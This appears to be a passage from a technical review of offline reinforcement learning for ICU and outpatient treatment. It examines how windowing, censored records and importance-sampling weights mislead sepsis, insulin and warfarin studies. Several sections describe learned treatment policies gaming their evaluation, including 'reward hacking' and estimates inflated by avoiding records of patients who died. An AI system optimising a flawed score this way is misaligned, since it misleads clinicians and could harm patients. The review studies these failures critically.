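Suppose each patient in a group has an average pressure of 62.5 before any treatment. For three quarters of them the pressure has been steady, and for the rest it has just fallen from 75 to 50. Doctors give a vasopressor to 30 per cent of the steady patients and 90 per cent of the others. A new policy that uses only the average would give it to everyone. The ratio is then 1/0.3, or 3.3, for steady patients and 1/0.9, or 1.1, for the others.

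The two types are equally common among the patients whom doctors treated, because 0.75 × 0.3 and 0.25 × 0.9 are both 0.225. Suppose that half of these patients survived. Treating everyone would give a survival of 75 per cent if the survivors were all steady patients, but 25 per cent if they were all patients whose pressure had fallen. An evaluator who sees only the average of 62.5 would estimate 50 per cent and, even with a million patients, would need the original readings to tell which of these is true.

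### Insulin adjustments within the same hour

Frost and colleagues measured how often causal inversion could occur in real records. Among 12,238 ICU patients in MIMIC-IV who had received continuous insulin infusions, they looked for glucose readings followed by a matching change in the insulin rate. They found 39,342 cases in which a reading above 10 mmol/L preceded an increase, with a median delay of 14 minutes. In another 2,049 cases, a reading below 3.9 mmol/L preceded a reduction or a stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes.

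They then divided the records into windows of one, two, three or four hours, using the one-window shift. More than 70 per cent of the pairs fell within a single window, and the share rose with window width. Suppose a patient's glucose is 7 mmol/L between 08:00 and 09:00. A reading at 09:10 shows 13, and a nurse increases the insulin at 09:24. The shifted one-hour table pairs the insulin increase with the glucose of 7 and places the glucose of 13 after it. A policy rewarded for normal glucose could learn from such records that extra insulin is harmful.

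Frost and colleagues count every pair that shares a window as inverted, so the 70 per cent measures how often a trigger and its response fall in the same window. It doesn't measure how often the averaged numbers point in the wrong direction, because that also depends on the other readings in the window. If the window contains several lower readings from after the increase, the average may still look reasonable.

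A short calculation explains why the share is so high. If the window edges have nothing to do with the patient, two events that are $d$ minutes apart fall in the same window of $W$ minutes with probability

$$1-\frac{d}{W}.$$

When a treatment follows a measurement by 14 minutes, both fall in the same window 77 per cent of the time with one-hour windows and 94 per cent of the time with four-hour windows. A researcher would need 28-minute windows to separate even half of such pairs. A similar problem probably arises wherever staff respond quickly, and they would usually respond faster to a blood pressure of 50 than to a high glucose.

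In the insulin data, averaging also hid many of the abnormally high and low readings, because they fell in windows with a normal average. Many windows contained two or more insulin adjustments, which the table merged into one.

### One, two, four or eight hours

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care, published between 2016 and 2026, and found that 43 had converted their data to regular intervals. A table in their preprint shows that 16 of these used only four-hour windows and 11 used one-hour windows. The shortest interval was 10 minutes and the longest, in a study of breast cancer screening, was six months.

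If four hours is too coarse, the obvious response is a shorter window. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Tang is also the first author of *Off by a beat*, and all four versions used the one-window shift. To keep the comparison fair, they used the same 18,377 ICU stays and scaled the fluid doses to the window length, so the highest fluid level was at least 500 mL in a one-hour window and at least 2,000 mL in a four-hour window. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value can be read as a survival percentage.

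Policies with different step sizes make different numbers of decisions, which complicates the evaluation, so Sun and Tang tested every policy on data with each of the four step sizes. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated its recommendation for four steps. Four-hour data has only one state per window, so to test a one-hour policy on it, they assumed that the policy's first recommendation would continue for the whole window.

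The table shows their results for the more stable of two training methods. The clinicians' value was 94.1.

| Step size in training | Value on 1-hour data | Effective sample size | Value on 4-hour data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall, but the evidence for this is thin. On one-hour data, the four-hour policy has the highest value but also the smallest effective sample size. On four-hour data, the first three policies are practically the same. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the one-hour policy on one-hour data is 93.5 to 97.9, which includes the clinicians' value.

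The shorter steps caused the small effective sample sizes, because each added decision is another point where the policy can differ from the doctors' choices. An 80-hour record contains 20 decisions with four-hour steps and 80 with one-hour steps. The test set had about 2,760 stays, but at the overall mortality of 5.9 per cent, an effective sample of 48 contains only about three deaths.

The ranking also changed with the training method. The results above use a nearest-neighbour model of the clinicians' choices, which looks up what doctors did for similar patients. When a neural network replaced this model, the value of the four-hour policy on one-hour data fell from 97.6 to 90.6, and 9 of the 16 selected policies fell below the researchers' minimum effective sample size. Sun and Tang also ran fitted Q-evaluation, but several of the reported confidence intervals do not contain their estimates.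 For example, one estimate is 94.38, but its interval runs from 94.69 to 94.90.

Shorter steps may still be better for patients, because a policy could respond after one hour instead of four. The test on four-hour data could not detect this advantage, since it allowed each policy only one decision per window. The insulin figures suggest that most triggers and their responses would still fall in the same window if windows were one hour long.

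### Keeping the real times

A semi-Markov decision process avoids fixed windows by letting steps vary in length, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process treats them all as equally long. Each record includes the time $\Delta t$ until the next decision. For the patient with septic shock, a record might start at 09:45, when the pressure is 50 and the doctor decides to give norepinephrine. If the doctor lowers the dose at 11:40, when the pressure is 82, the record ends there, with a $\Delta t$ of 115 minutes. This keeps the fall in pressure, the treatment and the recovery in the right order.

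The learning algorithm needs two changes. It adds up the rewards $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ that arrive between the two decisions, and it discounts the next state by the time that has actually passed. The target for the action value becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\Delta t-1}\gamma^i p_{i+1} + \gamma^{\Delta t}\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the value of the next state is multiplied by 0.93 if the next visit is a week away and by 0.75 if it is four weeks away. An algorithm that treats every visit as one step would multiply it by 0.99 in both cases.

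Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, applied this to warfarin, a drug used to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Patients visit a clinic at varying intervals for a clotting test, the INR, and the doctor may then change the dose. The researchers made semi-Markov versions of three existing algorithms. In a simple artificial environment with variable timing, only these versions found the best policy, and the researchers report similar results with warfarin data from randomized trials.

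The method needs to know the reward between visits, but nobody measures the INR then. Fatemi and colleagues drew a straight line between the two results, and argue that this is medically sound for their problem. Still, the line brings back a small part of the difficulty. If the target range is 2 to 3 and a patient's INR goes from 2.4 to 3.6 over four weeks, the line puts the patient above the range for the last two weeks. If the INR actually rose in the final three days, the reward penalizes more than a week in which the dose was fine.

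Researchers rarely use such models in medicine. Of the seven studies in the review by Frost and colleagues that had not converted their data to regular intervals, three already had regular data and three treated irregular visits as equally spaced. Only one, a later warfarin study whose team included several of the same researchers, modelled the irregular timing.

### A trial on virtual patients

Frost and colleagues compared fixed windows with a semi-Markov approach in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where they could run a learned policy and see what happened to the simulated patients. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of insulin algorithms.

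They used 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Eighteen were for training, six for validation and six for the final test. To imitate a clinician, they first trained a program by trial and error in the simulator and picked a version with about 70 to 80 per cent of its best performance, which left room for improvement. This program set the insulin rate at random intervals of between 10 minutes and 2 hours. The researchers recorded 10 million transitions and prepared the data in four ways:

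- The original version kept the real times between decisions.
- The interpolated version counted every 10-minute step as a new decision, even if the insulin rate stayed the same.
- The other two versions used windows of two hours and four hours, with the one-window shift.

They trained each of three algorithms 50 times on each version. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded doses. Implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning look for doses with a higher total reward, but stay close to those in the data. The reward was highest for normal glucose, with a large penalty if glucose became so extreme that the simulation had to stop.

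With the original timing, both Q-learning algorithms clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Results got steadily worse from the interpolated data to two-hour and then four-hour windows. All three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician when trained on four-hour windows, and scored up to 60 per cent lower than when trained on the original data. Implicit Q-learning on the interpolated data was the only combination of algorithm and converted data that outperformed the clinician, and it did so modestly. The pattern was similar in a simple navigation game in which a program must reach a goal without touching lava.

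Frost and colleagues then ran fitted Q-evaluation on each version of the data and compared its estimates with the policies' actual returns in the simulator. The estimates were fairly accurate for the original and interpolated data, but 1.5 to 3 times too high for the windowed data. A researcher with only the four-hour table would have concluded that the new policies were better than the clinician, when they were worse.

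This matters because 45 of the 50 studies in the review used only retrospective evaluation. Of the other five, three included a trial in people and two used a simulator. It also limits what Sun and Tang's comparison can show, because all of their scores come from windowed data. Policies with different step sizes could have similar estimates and still differ greatly at the bedside.

The four-hour Q-learning policies show what Laidlaw and colleagues call reward hacking. Their estimated return is high, but their true return is lower than that of the policy that produced the data. The error was in the states and in how they seemed to change after each dose. The reward was sound, and the researchers summed it correctly within each window.

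However, maximizing a distorted score cannot fully explain the failures, because behavioural cloning, which does not maximize any reward, also failed on the windowed data. Nearly all of its runs ended early because of extreme glucose levels. Much of the damage must therefore come from the mismatch between the training data and the simulator. A policy trained on four-hour averages learns doses meant to cover four hours, but in the test it received single readings and made a new decision every two hours or sooner. Frost and colleagues did not test the four-hour policies with four-hour averages and four-hour decisions, and the policies might have done better under those conditions.

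The trial also doesn't show whether the one-window shift helps, because all of the windowed data used it. There was no comparison with data in which the state and treatment came from the same window. The results are evidence against wide windows with the shift, but they don't support leaving the look-ahead bias in place.

Frost and colleagues list further limits. Their virtual patients have only a few measurements, so losing detail in one of them may matter more than it would in an ICU, where a policy can use dozens. They tested only algorithms that learn action values or copy doses directly, and none that first build a model of how patients change. The times between decisions were also random and did not depend on the patient's condition.

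That last assumption is the furthest from hospital practice. Nurses return sooner to a patient who looks worse, so the time between decisions reflects the staff's concern, as does the time since the last lactate test. A semi-Markov model's estimates may therefore be wrong if the new policy changes how soon staff return.

The simulator also marked every decision, including those that left the dose unchanged. Hospital records usually show a decision only when it changes the treatment. If a doctor examines the patient at 10:30 and decides to keep the norepinephrine dose the same, the database may not record that decision. A researcher who builds semi-Markov data from dose changes would then miss most decisions to wait. A single wrong timestamp could also still place the drug before the fall in blood pressure that prompted it.

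## What a policy learns from the point where the record stops

Even if every timestamp is correct, a patient's record can be censored, meaning that it stops before the course of illness does. The AI Clinician's code keeps at most 20 four-hour windows per stay, and many patients are still in intensive care when the twentieth window closes.

The database shows whether each patient was alive 90 days after admission, so the code adds one more transition to the end of every record, either into the survival state with a reward of +100 or into the death state with a reward of −100. Ji and colleagues call this "censoring with terminal rewards".

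A patient might be on norepinephrine in the twentieth window, come off it two days later, leave the ICU after another week and survive. In the processed data, the patient receives norepinephrine and the stay ends in survival at the next step. Riachi and colleagues consider rewards based on survival less prone to misspecification than rewards based on severity scores. The survival reward here does have the right value, but it comes nine days too early, and the treatment in those nine days is missing. Because the cut-off is a record boundary, the same patient in the same condition would have moved to another ICU state if the researchers had kept 30 windows.

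### A hundred endings in two thousand steps

Suppose 100 records all have exactly 20 windows because data collection stopped there, and none of the patients died or left the ICU earlier. With the added transitions, the data contain 100 endings in 2,000 windows. The transition model depends only on the patient's state and treatment, not on the number of the window. If the patients look much the same throughout, the model gives every window a 5 per cent chance of being the last. The share of simulated stays that end before the twentieth window is then

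$$1-0.95^{19}\approx 0.62,$$

although no real stay did.

The missing clock is enough to produce this figure. If all 100 patients had really gone home after the twentieth window, the counts and the 62 per cent would be the same. Censoring adds a different error, because it puts endings in states from which patients don't leave the ICU. Suppose clinicians gave a high vasopressor dose 200 times in some state, and 20 of those doses fell in the last window before the cut-off. All 20 patients needed further treatment, and 16 of them were alive at 90 days. The model would then give anyone who receives the dose in that state an 8 per cent chance of an immediate, successful end to the stay.

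Discounting gives survival a higher value when the stay ends sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99 per window, survival is worth 100 points if the stay ends in the first window but only 83 if it ends in the twentieth. If two treatments have the same survival rate, the algorithm will rate the one that seems to end the stay sooner higher.

In their reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues compared the average length of simulated and real stays. They simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy and got an average of 14.51 windows, against 14.42 in the data. Simulated mortality was 22.47 per cent, against a real rate of 22.5 per cent.

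However, the counting method almost guarantees this match. Let $n(s)$ be the average number of windows that a recorded stay spends in state $s$, $p_0(s)$ the share of stays that start there, and $\hat P(s'\mid s)$ the share of windows in $s$ that lead to $s'$. Every window in $s'$ is either the first of its stay or follows another window, so

$$n(s') = p_0(s') + \sum_s n(s)\,\hat P(s'\mid s).$$

If simulated stays start in the same mix of states as the recorded stays and run until they end, they satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution. The two sets must therefore have the same average time in each state, average length and mortality, even if the model predicts the course of individual stays poorly. In the example with 100 records, the simulated stays last exactly 20 windows on average, but half end by the fourteenth window and 13 per cent last beyond the fortieth. Ji and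 colleagues point out that a mismatch that may not show up in the average length is visible in the distribution of lengths.

The average length of simulated stays can differ from the average in the data if researchers alter the counts. Choudhary and colleagues removed actions that clinicians had rarely taken in a given state. Their simulated stays average 9.22 windows under the clinicians' policy, compared with 13.27 in the data, most likely because of this removal.

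### Simulated stays beside the medical notes

Ji and colleagues developed trajectory inspection to involve clinicians in finding errors of this kind before anyone uses a policy. It uses the model to simulate a real patient's course under the learned policy, then compares the result with the patient's chart and notes. Trajectory inspection works with any method that learns a model of how patients change. The team applied it to their replication of the AI Clinician on 20,090 admissions, simulating five stays of up to 20 windows for each starting point.

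Thousands of charts are too many to read, so two rules were used to find suspicious cases. The first, for unexpectedly aggressive treatment, selects states in which clinicians chose the recommended action at most 1 per cent of the time and that action is much more aggressive than usual care. Fifteen states met the 1 per cent limit. The second, for unexpectedly good outcomes, selects the starting states with the largest gap between the simulated rewards and the rewards that patients actually received.

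For the first rule, the researchers examined a state in which most measurements were normal and the white blood cell count was slightly raised. Clinicians most often gave 30 mL of fluid, about enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Of the 632 times this state occurred in the training data, clinicians chose their usual treatment 161 times and the one the policy recommended 6 times.

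One patient in this state was recovering from heart bypass surgery. Doctors had given her fluids and vasopressors in the first hours, then reduced or stopped both. Within a day she was awake and breathing without a ventilator. An X-ray had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors were using diuretics to remove the excess. She went home in good condition five days after the operation.

The simulations began 20 hours into her ICU stay, when the policy would have restarted both treatments at higher doses. Ji and colleagues judged that this would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs. In two of the five simulations, she left the ICU within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, and in most of the five she was still on the drug when she left. Doctors would normally wean a patient off vasopressors and watch for problems before discharge. The simulated blood pressure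 barely changed in the window after she received the drug, whereas a real patient responds within about half an hour.

The man chosen for the second rule had collapsed and had a large amount of fluid around his right lung. Doctors drained it, treated him for pneumonia, and found stage IIIA lung cancer. They began to reduce his vasopressors 44 hours into the record. Twelve days after the record stopped, he, his family and his doctors decided on comfort care, and he died soon afterwards.

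The patient survived for 90 days in all five simulations. Two of the simulations ended after four hours and another after twelve, although the average ICU stay is 3.3 days. The policy mainly suggested limiting fluids and vasopressors, which almost certainly would not have cured his cancer. The policy also had little information about the cancer, because the released code omits an index of chronic illness that the published paper lists among the state variables, and the doctors identified the cancer only after he arrived.

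His death alone does not show that the model was wrong. If a perfect model gave a patient a 90 per cent chance of survival, all five simulated outcomes would be survival 59 per cent of the time, and some of those patients would still die. A rule that selects the largest gaps will tend to pick those patients. The notes are better evidence against the model because they make both the quick discharge and the recovery implausible.

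### From two patients to the whole dataset

When an earlier critic published one patient's chart in 2019, Komorowski and colleagues replied that they did not believe in "proof-by-example", because living systems always produce outliers. Ji and colleagues accept that their two cases do not prove that the model is fundamentally flawed. They used the cases to choose three questions, which they then investigated in the whole dataset.

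They first asked why simulated stays ended so early. To rule out the new policy as the cause, they simulated stays using the clinicians' own treatment choices. The distribution of real stay lengths had a hump, and a large group of stays was cut off at 20 windows. Simulated stays were most often short, and longer ones were steadily rarer. Before the twentieth window, the model also predicted a higher average chance of an immediate ending than the share of stays that actually ended.

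Ji and colleagues attribute the excess of early endings partly to censoring. The model has to reproduce the overall number of endings, but it can't place a large group of them at the twentieth window, so it spreads them over earlier ones. This explanation is convincing, but the study doesn't measure how much of the excess comes from censoring. A model that doesn't track elapsed time would also spread real discharges too widely. Separating the two effects would require rebuilding the model without the endings that the code added to censored records.

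The researchers then looked into the high vasopressor doses, which were probably recommended because of small samples. All six patients in the bypass patient's state who had received the recommended aggressive treatment survived. Of the 161 who had received the usual treatment, 148 (92 per cent) survived. If both treatments had the same survival rate, all six patients would still survive about 60 per cent of the time. If the state had five such rarely used treatments, at least one would almost certainly have no deaths, and the algorithm would tend to pick it.

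The same pattern appeared in the 100 states where clinicians had most rarely chosen the recommended action. They had chosen it 1.5 per cent of the time, or about 6.4 times per state, barely above the minimum of five that the AI Clinician's developers required. They had chosen the most common action in each state 154.5 times on average. That action included no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the policy recommended one in 87 of them, and a large dose in 49. These states account for 26 per cent of all transitions in the training data, so the problem is not confined to a few unusual patients.

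Komorowski and colleagues wrote that their system does not suggest decisions that clinicians almost never made, which is true of most states but hardly true of these 100.

### Leaving intensive care on a vasopressor

The third question was why simulated patients left the ICU while still on vasopressors. The table shows how often surviving patients received the drug in the last window of their stay. A large dose is one in the upper half of the doses clinicians gave.

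| Stays ending in survival | On any vasopressor | On a large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded stays that ended in discharge | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Recorded stays that the cut-off censored | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulated stays under the learned policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Windowing probably explains much of the 4.9 per cent, since a dose that ended early in the last window still counts for all four hours. Censoring explains the higher figure in the second row, because those patients had not left.

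Neither can account for the third row directly. Of the 8,271 recorded discharges and 1,714 censored stays combined, just under 6 per cent ended on a vasopressor. Stays simulated with the clinicians' doses should end on the drug about as often, by the same counting argument as for average length. The rise to 52.8 per cent must therefore come mainly from the learned policy's choices.

Those choices could produce it in two ways. The policy may favour vasopressors in states where the data link them to an immediate, successful ending, which would be a clear case of exploiting the record. Or it may give vasopressors to far more patients, partly because of the small samples, so that the drug is often running when a simulated stay happens to end. The share of all simulated windows that include a vasopressor would help distinguish the two, but Ji and colleagues do not report it. If that share were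 also about half, there would be no sign that the policy gave vasopressors preferentially in states linked to these endings.

The researchers describe the model as treating discharge on vasopressors as a desirable goal, but say only that windowing and censoring "may" be responsible. They did not train a new policy with any of the three problems corrected, so how much each one contributed is unknown. They also did not show that the policy would harm real patients, although their clinical review gives good reason to expect harm in the bypass case.

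### The ending rule in later studies

Researchers have since done more to address rare doses than to address the point where the record stops. Choudhary and colleagues set a minimum of 20 observations. At that minimum, a treatment that made no difference in the example above would have a perfect record by chance 19 per cent of the time, instead of 60. Sun and Tang used an algorithm that excludes actions whose estimated probability under the clinicians' policy is too low. Choudhary and colleagues also removed the discount, which takes away the reward for finishing early, but they kept the transition from the last recorded window to the patient's 90-day outcome.

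Much of the recent work uses the same kind of ending. Sun and Tang's records still stop 52 hours after the onset of sepsis, and their policy earns 100 points if the patient is alive at discharge or at the end of the record. Tan and colleagues describe a survival reward at the last step as a widely used baseline. *medDreamer* (2025), which trains a policy partly on imagined patient histories, rewards survival at the end of each episode and gives smaller rewards for changes in organ failure and lactate.

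Studies differ, however, in which patients they count as survivors. The man with lung cancer died about 12 days after his record stopped, so the AI Clinician's rule assigns his last window a reward of −100. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a 72-hour window and counts only deaths within 48 hours of the final observation. Under that rule he counts as a survivor, so the same treatment earns a positive reward.

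In their baseline rewards, Xu and colleagues used survival to ICU discharge instead of 90-day survival, arguing that a policy should be judged only on outcomes it can control. If a patient dies 60 days after going home, a penalty could teach the policy that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake. This argument is reasonable, but the shorter horizon doesn't remove the censoring. Their sepsis records stop 48 hours after diagnosis, and a patient who is still in the ICU at that point may survive because of later treatment that the data omit.

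One recent reward design could push a policy to finish quickly. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), a language model chooses treatments by querying a learned simulation of the patient. It gains 15 points if the patient survives, loses 15 if the patient dies, and loses 5 if it keeps querying the simulation without reaching either ending in the permitted number of steps. The last penalty is presumably meant to prevent endless queries, but it could also make a slow recovery score lower than a fast one.

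Some studies leave out the final outcome, so their rewards don't treat the end of the record as the patient leaving the ICU. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a continuous reward based on organ failure. *ClinSDT* (2026) rewards each fall in SAPS-II, a severity score. If we ignore the discount, the intermediate scores cancel, as the potentials do in Xu and colleagues' reward. Only the first and last scores count, so the total still depends on when the record stops. A fall from 50 to 30 earns 20 points if it comes before the record stops and none if it comes the next day.

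A more direct remedy would be to give the model a separate transition table for each window number, so that it could place the artificial endings at the twentieth window. But the original study's 17,083 stays contain only about 250,000 windows, or roughly 13 for each combination of state and action. Dividing them among twenty tables would leave an average of less than one per combination in each table. A neural network that reads the patient's whole history, such as the one Sun and Tang used, might learn to count windows by itself, though it could then also learn to treat patients differently as the cut-off approaches.

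Researchers could instead mark the last window as "still in intensive care" and use a separate model to predict survival from there. This would keep the 90-day outcome without inventing a discharge, but the prediction would assume that doctors continued their usual care. Methods for censored data, such as those in *Censoring-Aware Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Censored Outcomes* (2025), address a somewhat different problem, because in the sepsis data the outcome is usually known and the treatment leading up to it is missing.

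### When treatment no longer aims at survival

Comfort care makes the end of a patient's record harder to interpret. As in the study of copied treatment withdrawal described earlier, the data show that a doctor stopped a vasopressor just before the patient died, but not that nobody was trying to prolong the patient's life.

The AI Clinician's developers therefore excluded patients who had probably moved to comfort care. As Ji and colleagues describe the rule, it removes a patient who meets all three of these conditions:

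- The patient died within 24 hours of the end of the data collection window.
- The patient received vasopressors at some point.
- The vasopressors had stopped by the end of data collection.

The rule can only infer a decision to move to comfort care from its consequences, and the result depends on where the record stops. If two patients come off vasopressors for the same reason, and one dies 23 hours after data collection ends and the other 25 hours after, the rule excludes only the first. It also misses patients who moved to comfort care without ever receiving a vasopressor.

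Excluding patients who die within a day of stopping vasopressors can also remove the wrong patients. Suppose 100 patients come off vasopressors in their last window. Six are in comfort care and die within a day, four die within a day even though their doctors were still trying to save them, and 90 survive. Mortality is 10 per cent with no exclusions and 4.3 per cent among the 94 patients whose treatment was aimed at survival. The rule removes all ten deaths, which makes stopping the drug look completely safe and hides the four unexpected deaths that a policy most needs to learn from.

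The man with lung cancer stays in the data because he died long after the 24-hour limit. Keeping him is right in one respect, since his doctors were still treating him for survival during the recorded period. But they were reducing his vasopressors because he was getting better, and the algorithm receives −100 at the end of that recovery because of his cancer and a decision made 12 days later. Ji and colleagues add that doctors may already know during the recorded period that comfort has become the goal, while the reward still depends only on survival.

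A recorded time for the change to comfort care would let researchers end the stay at that decision instead of guessing from the death.

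## Policies that score well by setting aside the patients who died

Deaths can drop out of an evaluation even when no exclusion rule removes them. In importance sampling, if the new policy would rarely or never choose the treatment given to a patient who died, that patient's weight is zero or close to it, and the death has little or no effect on the estimate. An algorithm that searches for the highest estimate can therefore raise it by avoiding the treatments given to patients who did badly, whether or not the alternatives are any better.

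Suppose 100 patients each need one decision. On arrival 80 are moderately ill, and 76 of them survive. The other 20 are severely ill, and 10 of them survive, so overall survival is 86 per cent. A new policy treats the moderately ill exactly as the doctors did. For the severely ill it recommends a dose that doctors give to one such patient in a hundred, and none of these 20 received it. The moderately ill patients therefore get a weight of 1 and the severely ill get 0. The weighted estimate of survival is 76/80, or 95 per cent, and it leaves out ten of the 14 deaths. If the unusual dose would save only 30 per cent of the severely ill, the policy's true survival rate is 82 per cent, lower than the doctors' 86 per cent.

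Here the dose looks good because nobody received it, unlike the rare high doses in the AI Clinician, which looked good because a handful of patients had received them and survived.

### Where the extra survival comes from

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, call this propensity overfitting, after the statistician's word for the probability of receiving a treatment. They split the weighted estimate into three parts. Let $x$ be a type of patient on arrival, $\hat p(x)$ the share of patients of that type in the data, and $W(x)$ their share of the total weight. Let $v^\pi(x)$ be the true average result of the new policy for that type, and $\bar r(x)$ the weighted average of their recorded results. Then

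$$\hat v = \underbrace{\sum_x \hat p(x)\,v^\pi(x)}_{\text{value for these patients}} + \underbrace{\sum_x \big(W(x)-\hat p(x)\big)\,v^\pi(x)}_{\text{shift between types}} + \underbrace{\sum_x W(x)\big(\bar r(x)-v^\pi(x)\big)}_{\text{error within types}} .$$

The paper prints the middle difference with its sign reversed. In the example, the first term is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82, the true survival rate. The severely ill make up 20 per cent of the patients but receive no weight, so the middle term is 0.2 × 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.13. If 95 per cent is also the true survival rate of the moderately ill, the last term is zero and the total is the inflated 0.95.

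The middle term should be zero because a policy decides how to treat patients and has no influence over who arrives. The weights respect this on average. If doctors choose action $a$ for type $x$ with probability $\pi_b(a\mid x)$, the expected weight of a patient of that type is

$$\sum_a \pi_b(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_e(a\mid x)}{\pi_b(a\mid x)} = \sum_a \pi_e(a\mid x) = 1 .$$

A severely ill patient has a 1 per cent chance of a weight of 100 and a 99 per cent chance of a weight of 0, so the expected weight is 1. But in a finite database the average weight for a type of patient can be far from 1, and the usual training objective does not keep it close.

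Liu and colleagues use an artificial problem to show how far an algorithm can inflate a policy's estimated value by avoiding the actions in records with poor rewards. Each case needs one choice from a long list of actions. In half of the cases, one action earns 1 and all the others earn 0. In the other half, half of the actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5. The best possible policy earns 1 in the first half and −1 in the second, so its value is 0. The database has fewer records than there are actions, and only one record has a positive reward. A policy can repeat the action from that record and, in every other case, choose an action that the data don't contain. Only the one good record then has any weight, so the estimate is 1. If the policy picks its unseen actions at random from a very long list, its true value is about −1.5.

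Long stays make this easier, because a single disagreement can remove a patient. Another of their examples resembles a risky operation. Half of the patients do well at once and score 1, while the other half need a series of further treatments and score −5 whichever treatments they receive. The operation's true value is therefore −2. With 19 further decisions between two options, there are 524,288 possible sequences of follow-up treatment, and most databases will lack nearly all of them. If a policy recommends the operation followed by a missing sequence, its weighted estimate includes only the patients who did well at once, so it is again 1.

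### Why the usual safeguards miss it

The standard defence against overfitting is to score the policy on patients not used in training. This works when a policy has fitted chance patterns in the training data, but a policy that avoids a recognisable type of patient will avoid the same type in new data. In the 100-patient example, there is an 82 per cent chance ($0.99^{20}$) that none of another 20 severely ill patients received the unusual dose, in which case the held-out estimate will again be near 95 per cent. If exactly one did, that patient has a weight of 100, compared with a total of 80 for the moderately ill patients. The estimate is then 98 per cent if the patient survives and 42 per cent if not.

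Changing the reward scale doesn't help either. With ordinary importance sampling, scoring a death as 0 instead of −100 removes the gain from discarding it. But most sepsis studies use the weighted version, in which adding a constant $c$ to every return gives

$$\frac{\sum_n w_n (G_n + c)}{\sum_n w_n} = \hat V_{\text{WIS}} + c .$$

Every policy's estimate rises by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

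Restricting the policy to actions that doctors take with some minimum probability is more promising. But the unusual dose in the example still passes a minimum of 1 per cent, although no severely ill patient in the data received it. Researchers also have to estimate the doctors' probabilities, usually with a neural network or by looking up similar patients, and an estimate that is slightly too high allows more such doses. Penalising the variance of the policy's estimated value can also miss the problem, because avoiding a small group of patients may hardly change that variance.

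Liu and colleagues measured this problem in a simulator of chemotherapy for slow-growing brain tumours, where they could run each policy to find its true value. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy found by trial and error gets 100. When they limited the policy to actions that were likely enough under the recorded dosing schedule, its true score averaged 77, and the estimate from held-out data was on average 16 points too high. These averages come from five runs and have standard errors of about 14 points, so the results varied greatly between runs.

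### Allowing only what similar patients received

Their remedy limits each patient's options to what similar patients received. An action is eligible for a patient if someone in the data received it at the same step of the stay, while in a state within a chosen distance $\delta$ of the patient's own.

The algorithm then maximizes the weighted estimate, minus a variance penalty, over policies that choose only eligible actions. In the 100-patient example, a policy can no longer choose the unusual dose for severely ill patients, and any dose it can still choose brings some of them back into the estimate.

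Liu and colleagues prove that the single-step weights in the neighbourhood of any recorded patient then add up to at least $1-\delta L|\mathcal A|$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $L$ limits how quickly the policy's probabilities can change between similar patients. This guarantee is weak. With 25 actions, the bound is positive only if $\delta L$ is below 0.04, and even then it guarantees at most one patient's worth of weight in a neighbourhood that may contain dozens. Over many steps, that one similar patient may also drop out at the next decision.

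The eligible-actions policy did better than the theorem guarantees. In the tumour simulator its true score was 96, and the held-out estimate was about one point too low. When the researchers changed the simulator so that the state contained everything relevant, the policy scored 90, while a cautious value-learning method scored almost 100. The eligible-actions policy therefore seems to have an advantage in problems where the state leaves out something relevant, which probably include sepsis.

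The sepsis experiment used 14,971 patients from MIMIC-III. The reward was 100 for survival at 90 days and 0 for death, so estimates can be read as survival percentages. The effective sample size in the table measures how many patients each estimate actually depends on.

| Restriction on the policy | Estimate on test patients | Bootstrap interval | Effective sample size | Share of training weight on deaths |
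|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions | 92.3 | 90.9 to 95.8 | 437 | 2.8% |
| Minimum probability under the doctors' policy | 90.2 | 87.2 to 93.3 | 298 | 0.1% |
| Variance penalty only | 86.9 | 83.5 to 89.7 | 289 | 0.3% |
| None (the clinicians' own treatment) | 81.1 | 79.8 to 82.2 | 2,995 | not reported |

The clinicians' score implies that about 19 per cent of the test patients died. Deaths therefore carry far less weight than their share of patients under every learned policy, including the one with eligible actions. The paper's appendix, however, puts deaths at over 60 per cent of the dataset, which is inconsistent with the clinicians' score.

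With rewards of 0 and 100, the share of weight on deaths in the last column equals the estimated mortality, so 0.1 per cent means an estimated survival of 99.9 per cent in the training data. Liu and colleagues take this column as a sign that their method avoids fewer of the patients who died, but a policy that really prevented nearly all deaths would produce the same figure, and they acknowledge that an excellent policy may give avoidable deaths little weight. The drop in estimated survival between training and test data is better evidence of avoidance. If the weights and test scores come from the same policies, the drop was about 5 points with eligible actions, 10 with the minimum probability and 13 with the variance penalty alone.

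Even the best of these test scores is somewhat suspect. It implies that different doses of fluid and vasopressor would prevent more than half of all deaths, and testing on a held-out set cannot rule out that the policy still avoids some of the sickest patients.

### Effective sample size

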